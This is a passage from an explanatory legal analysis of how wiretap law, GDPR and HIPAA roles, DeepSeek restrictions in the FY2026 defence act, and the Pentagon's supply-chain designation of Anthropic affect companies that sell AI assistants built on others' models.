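ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call, because Domino's had routed the call to its servers. The argument is reasonable, since Taylor was talking to the software and no Domino's employee was on the line. But the judge relied on Taylor's belief that she had called Domino's and was speaking to Domino's. A vendor whose agent introduced itself by the vendor's name would have a better chance with this argument.

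Finally, ConverseNow argued that nobody had a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". The judge focused instead on the card details and let a second claim proceed under section 632, which prohibits recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent.

### Proving what the vendor could do and what it did

The outcome for the same software can depend on what the complaint says about it. In a case about Salesforce's chat software, the first complaint failed because it did not show that Salesforce could do more than pass messages to its client Kaiser. The second succeeded after the plaintiffs explained how Salesforce used the messages to train AI models.

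A vendor's silence about data use may not protect it. In a case about Capital One's use of Amazon Connect, Amazon's terms allowed it to use calls to improve its AI. The court added that nothing showed the service was incapable of using the data for other purposes. A contract that prohibits such use should help a vendor, and technical limits would help more. Neither guarantees that the vendor will succeed under the capability test, because judges have not agreed on whether the test covers what a vendor is allowed to do or what it could physically do.

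Plaintiffs need stronger evidence later in a case. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a woman who had used the chat feature on Converse's website. According to Mayer Brown (2025), her evidence showed at most that Converse's vendor could read her messages, not that it had read them in transit. The court also found no evidence of an unauthorised connection to a telephone line, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

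After that decision, the capability test still determines whether a vendor is an outsider. A plaintiff must also prove that the outsider tapped, read or tried to read something. This may be easier to prove with a voice agent than with a chat vendor, because the agent has to process the caller's words to answer.

When the third party accesses a communication also matters. Mayer Brown reports that, in a case involving Prudential, a court rejected a section 631 claim because the third party had not accessed the communications in transit. The seller of the contract assistant would therefore reduce its risk under section 631 by analysing calls only after they ended, although recording them unannounced could still violate section 632.

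### Later rulings and new lawsuits

Another federal court in California adopted the capability test in November 2025, in a case against the call-analytics company Invoca. Two months later, an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim against RingCentral, whose phone service had transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) explains that the plaintiff had sued only under the federal Wiretap Act. That law exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court found that AI analysis was essential to RingCentral's service.

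A company that hosts a language model would find that exemption harder to use, because it sells inference and does not usually carry phone calls. But federal law generally requires only one participant's consent, so the customer's consent will often protect everyone in the chain.

A lawsuit against Granola, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings, challenges that protection. Granola captures sound from the user's computer, so no visible bot joins the meeting. One person's consent does not count under the federal law if the purpose of the interception is to commit another crime or civil wrong. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that the plaintiff argues that violating CIPA meets that condition. If courts agreed, California's requirement that everyone consent could in effect become part of federal law for such calls.

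Google won an early ruling in July 2026 in a case about Gemini's access to Gmail, Chat and Meet. The court found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which in federal court requires a concrete harm, because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, a law journal article, contrasts Ambriz with the Ninth Circuit's August 2025 decision in Popa v. Microsoft, and links the decline of the capability theory to standing. "Collapse" is too strong, since the court in the Invoca case adopted the capability test three months after Popa.

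Plaintiffs can also avoid the federal standing rule by suing in state court. One woman did this, bringing only state-law claims, after SoundHound's voice agent answered her call to Chipotle. She heard that the call "will be recorded", but argues that this did not tell her another company would receive her words and use them to improve its AI.

### What California changed in 2026

California amended CIPA in September 2026, but the amendment barely affects these claims. The original bill, SB 690, would have exempted any "commercial business purpose", which could have covered most AI call software. The Assembly committee considered that exemption too broad because it could protect secret recordings as well as ordinary website operations.

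The final law removes private lawsuits over "pen registers", tools that record addressing information but not content, when the claim concerns a website or app. Only the state's attorney general can bring those claims against private businesses, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026), which expected the change to take effect on 1 January 2027. Private plaintiffs can still sue under sections 631 and 632. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom wrote, when he signed the bill, that other old parts of CIPA were also open to abuse. Further changes are therefore possible.

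### One message under EU and US health privacy law

The vendors in these cases dealt directly with the business or user whose conversations they handled. A contract assistant may pass the conversation on to another company that rents it a model and hosts it. EU data protection law has a term for each company in that chain.

Suppose a manufacturer's lawyer asks the assistant, "Can we end Jana Weber's contract after her second sick note?" Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the manufacturer is the controller, because it decides why and how to use Weber's data. The seller is a processor, because it handles the data on the manufacturer's behalf. The host is a sub-processor, a processor that the seller brings in. The seller needs the manufacturer's authorisation to use the host, must bind it to equivalent data protection duties, and remains liable to the manufacturer if the host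 breaches them.

US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) create a similar chain when a hospital sends patient information. The table compares the two.

| Company | What it does with the message | Role under the GDPR | Role under HIPAA, if the customer is a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Decides why to send it | Controller | Covered entity |
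| Seller of the assistant | Adds instructions and documents | Processor | Business associate |
| Host | Runs the model | Sub-processor | Subcontractor, and itself a business associate |
| Developer that only supplied the weights | Never receives it | None | None |

If the developer also hosts the model, it takes the host's role. A relay would normally be a sub-processor too, since it handles the message even if it adds nothing. Under HIPAA, a relay might claim the narrow exception for companies that merely transmit information, but it would lose that argument if it kept prompts longer than transmission requires.

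#### When the host wants to train on the message

A host that trains its own general model on Weber's message is using the data for its own purpose, so under the GDPR it becomes a controller for that training. It remains a sub-processor for the answer it sends back. As a controller, it needs its own legal basis for using the data, which is especially hard to find for health information. If the manufacturer instead instructs the host to fine-tune a private model, the host can remain a processor.

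The GDPR is closer to the actual-use test than to the capability test. A host that has the right to train on messages but has never done so is not yet a controller for training. In California, the same unused right could help a plaintiff show that the host is a third party to the conversation.

Under HIPAA, by contrast, a business associate may use patient information only as its contract and the rules allow. A host that trains on the information without permission breaks the rules but remains a business associate. The hospital cannot permit every use itself, and training a host's general model would usually require patients' authorisation or properly de-identified data.

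#### Anthropic's models in Copilot

A contract can also change a supplier's role while the product stays much the same. When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's models in its business version of Copilot in 2025, customers who turned them on sent data to Anthropic under Anthropic's own terms. In January 2026 Microsoft made Anthropic a sub-processor, which put that use under Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement.

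Microsoft therefore has to answer to its customers for how Anthropic handles the data. The change did not require a new model or a more elaborate harness. The new label still has to match how the data is used, because under the GDPR a sub-processor that starts using data for its own purposes becomes a controller, whatever the contract says.

### Whether added work makes a difference

Rights over the data usually matter more here than the amount of work in the product. A relay that keeps every prompt and reserves the right to train on it is in a weaker position than an agent whose seller and host both give up that right. The size of the harness does not determine who is a controller, and a product built from a two-line prompt can handle the same patient record as one that took years to build.

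Product design still has some effect under wiretap law. Software that detects a caller's mood or suggests replies is harder to compare to a tape recorder than software that only stores sound. But RingCentral benefited from making AI analysis central to its service, so adding features does not always increase the legal risk.

The seller of the call feature has more control over consent and data use than over which test a judge will apply. It could announce at the start of each call that its AI is listening and name the companies that receive the audio or transcript. It could also choose a host that stores nothing and has no right to train on the calls. If the haulage firm's manager hears the announcement and objects, the customer needs a way to turn the feature off and continue the call.

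## Bans and purchasing rules that follow a model into products

If the law forbids a customer to use the model inside a contract assistant, choosing a careful host does not help the seller. A restriction can apply to an app, to services bought from the model's developer, to the model's weights wherever they run, or to any product that contains the model. Suppose version 3 of the assistant, the one with document retrieval, uses DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model hosted by an American cloud company.

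| What the restriction covers | Does it affect the assistant? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | No, because the customer never opens the app |
| Services bought from DeepSeek | No, because the MIT licence lets the cloud company run the model without dealing with DeepSeek |
| The weights, wherever they run | Yes, because the cloud company has to stop running the model |
| Any product containing the model | Yes, because the customer may not use the assistant, whoever hosts the model |

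The right scope for a ban depends on the risk. A user of DeepSeek's app sends data to the company, and a ban on the app stops that. A copy of the model hosted in America doesn't have to send DeepSeek anything, but it would still contain any bias or hidden flaw in the weights.

### The two DeepSeek bans in the 2026 defence act

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 restricts DeepSeek in two places. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* describes a ban on DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems, which the act words as a ban on a "covered application". If that term means only DeepSeek's own apps and services, the ban does not cover an American-hosted copy of the model.

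Section 1532, which applies to the Pentagon and its contractors, has wider wording. The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed. It also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from companies that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of. A DeepSeek model is covered even if it is hosted in America or offered under another name. A product built on the model is very likely covered too, because anyone who uses the product also uses the model.

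The Pentagon had to remove this AI from its systems and devices, and contractors may not use it "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the Pentagon. An aircraft manufacturer could not use the DeepSeek version of the assistant to review supply contracts for a fighter jet, but could use it to review the lease on a civilian office. If the seller has no Pentagon contract itself, it breaks no rule by offering the assistant. The Pentagon can grant waivers case by case, for example for research, security testing or critical missions.

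An earlier ban on equipment from companies such as Huawei went further by stopping contractors from using it even in their non-federal operations, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

Section 1532 does not mention fine-tuning. A lightly fine-tuned DeepSeek model would probably still be covered, particularly if the company used LoRA, which leaves all the original weights in place. A company that had done most of the training itself could argue that it, not DeepSeek, had developed the resulting model. The act doesn't specify how much training is enough, so a contractor that relied on this argument would be taking a risk.

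The act requires the Secretary of Defense only to "consider" guidance excluding risky AI from other companies, including any based in China. If the Secretary issues such guidance for a model, contractors may not use that model for Pentagon work either. Kimi K3 is therefore covered only if the Secretary issues guidance that includes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section as if it already prohibited systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text leaves that decision to the Secretary.

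Contractors now have to investigate where the AI in their tools came from and who owns its developer, as the law firm Freshfields points out. That can be difficult. Cursor's users, for example, had to discover for themselves that Composer 2 was based on Kimi. A product may also call several models during one task, or switch models without telling the customer. A seller that wants defence customers needs to be able to list every model its product uses and guarantee that the list won't change without notice.

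### Downloading information or making a transaction

The US government can decide what it buys, so it can exclude Chinese open-weight models from its purchases. A general ban would require a separate legal power to stop private companies from using a file they have downloaded.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and expert on export and transaction controls, doubts that existing powers are sufficient. As Interconnected reported in July 2026, he argues that courts might treat downloading open weights as an exempt transfer of "information" rather than a service or other transaction that the government can control.

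A contract with the developer is much easier to restrict, and Interconnected gives two examples of how. Under the rarely used ICTS rule, the Commerce Department can block technology transactions with companies linked to foreign adversaries if it finds a national security risk. The government could also put the developer on a sanctions list, which would make it illegal for Americans to do business with it.

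The Kimi K3 licence may move large hosts from the first situation to the second, because it requires them to sign an agreement with Moonshot. If the US government prohibited such agreements, a large host could no longer get the permission the licence requires. Application companies that rent K3 from that host would lose access too, even if they had never dealt with Moonshot.

The seller of version 5, the lightly fine-tuned assistant, could be better placed. If it runs K3 on its own machines and needs no agreement with Moonshot, it can still use Harrell's argument, as can a host too small to need an agreement. But the argument is untested, and the government could reply that accepting a licence with conditions is itself a dealing with the developer.

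### Washington's position on Chinese open models

In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restrictions and then appeared to retreat. According to Notebookcheck, Axios reported on 20 July that the options included the Commerce Department's Entity List. Four days later Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was defending open models. At that point the government had issued no order, regulation or ban.

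Notebookcheck describes the Entity List as a blocklist and concludes that a listing would cut off access to Kimi without a special licence. That probably overstates the effect on published weights, because the list mainly controls exports to a listed firm, while downloaded weights come from the firm.

American hosts, including Amazon, kept adding K3 after July. Their revenue-sharing deals with Moonshot give the government more transactions to block if it reverses its position, but also give large American companies a reason to oppose a ban.

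### The "any lawful use" rule

The Pentagon has also restricted an American model, Anthropic's Claude, over the terms on which Anthropic supplied it. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract through which the department buys AI services. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

This rule affects application companies as well as developers. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors. A company that sells the Pentagon a product built on another company's model can't promise to allow every lawful use if its supplier prohibits some of them. It has to either persuade the supplier to change its terms or find another model.

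Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the mass surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account of the talks.

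### What the Anthropic designation meant for contractors

On 27 February, after Anthropic refused the clause, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The three Pentagon measures differed greatly in how far they applied to other companies' products that used Claude.

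| Measure | What it prohibited contractors from doing | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence | Ruled unlawful on 27 August |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Using Anthropic as a subcontractor on national security systems | Set aside on 27 August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work | Upheld on 25 September and still in force |

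Hegseth's announcement resembled the Huawei ban in its reach, but Venable noted at the time that no comparable law clearly supported it. The government later conceded that the announcement had no statutory basis. By then, several law firms had warned clients that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

Section 3252 turned out to be much narrower. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. They said a contractor with a general licence could even use Claude to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately prohibited it.

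The FASCSA designation is the one that still matters. It barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work but let them use Claude for other clients, according to an April order by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

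Suppose the aircraft manufacturer's contract assistant runs on Claude. The manufacturer can use the assistant for civilian business. If the assistant becomes part of a Pentagon computer system, the designation clearly excludes it. It is less certain whether the manufacturer can use it as an office tool to review supply contracts for a fighter jet. Anthropic only supplies the API to the assistant's seller and has no role in the jet project, so the manufacturer could argue that Anthropic isn't a subcontractor. But JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* describes the restriction as a bar on any use of Anthropic for Pentagon work on covered systems.

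This argument is harder to make about the DeepSeek ban because the ban prohibits a contractor's "use" of the AI, whether or not DeepSeek is a subcontractor. On the government's own reading of Section 3252, a contractor could write Pentagon software with a coding tool based on Claude, but the DeepSeek ban would rule out a tool based on DeepSeek.

Contractors also faced paperwork whose legal basis was unclear. In July, Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the FASCSA designation could trigger contract clauses requiring contractors to monitor, report and reduce their use of Claude. In a joint brief with other technology associations, the industry group TechNet (2026) argued that the designation imposed significant compliance burdens with no justified connection to the original dispute.

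Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected by the measures. In the California case, the company gave evidence that they could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Both statements could be true if the legal restriction was narrow but cautious contractors dropped Claude altogether.

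### Why two courts reached different results

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, not a company that openly disagrees about contract terms.

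The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

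Both courts considered how much control a developer keeps over a model inside someone else's system. In California, undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. Cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new model before using it. The D.C. Circuit answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

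That is true of nearly every model developer, so it can't by itself explain why Anthropic was a special risk. The majority's case depends more on Anthropic's refusal to allow two uses and on an incident in which one of its executives questioned a contractor about using Claude in a military operation. The government said this made it doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that the incident was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

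Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it was harder to explain why it also needed to remove Claude from contractors' products. The majority accepted that a "clean break" avoided the delay and expense of examining how every prime contractor used Claude. That reason is practical, but it means a contractor can lose a harmless product because the government doesn't want to check it. Lin noted that ordinary purchasing rules already had ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those were inadequate.

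Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation. The supplier's choice would also affect an application company, which could lose its defence customers over a negotiation it took no part in.

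### The designation's present status

The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the federal government, had removed Anthropic from its purchasing programmes in February. It restored the company in April, after Lin temporarily blocked the measures, and again allowed other suppliers to integrate Anthropic's products into their systems. Lin's August ruling leaves civilian agencies free to choose Claude or another model.

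The September decision, however, lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*).

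The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until a court or the Pentagon changes the designation, a seller whose assistant runs on Claude may need to offer defence contractors a version with a different model and test it separately.
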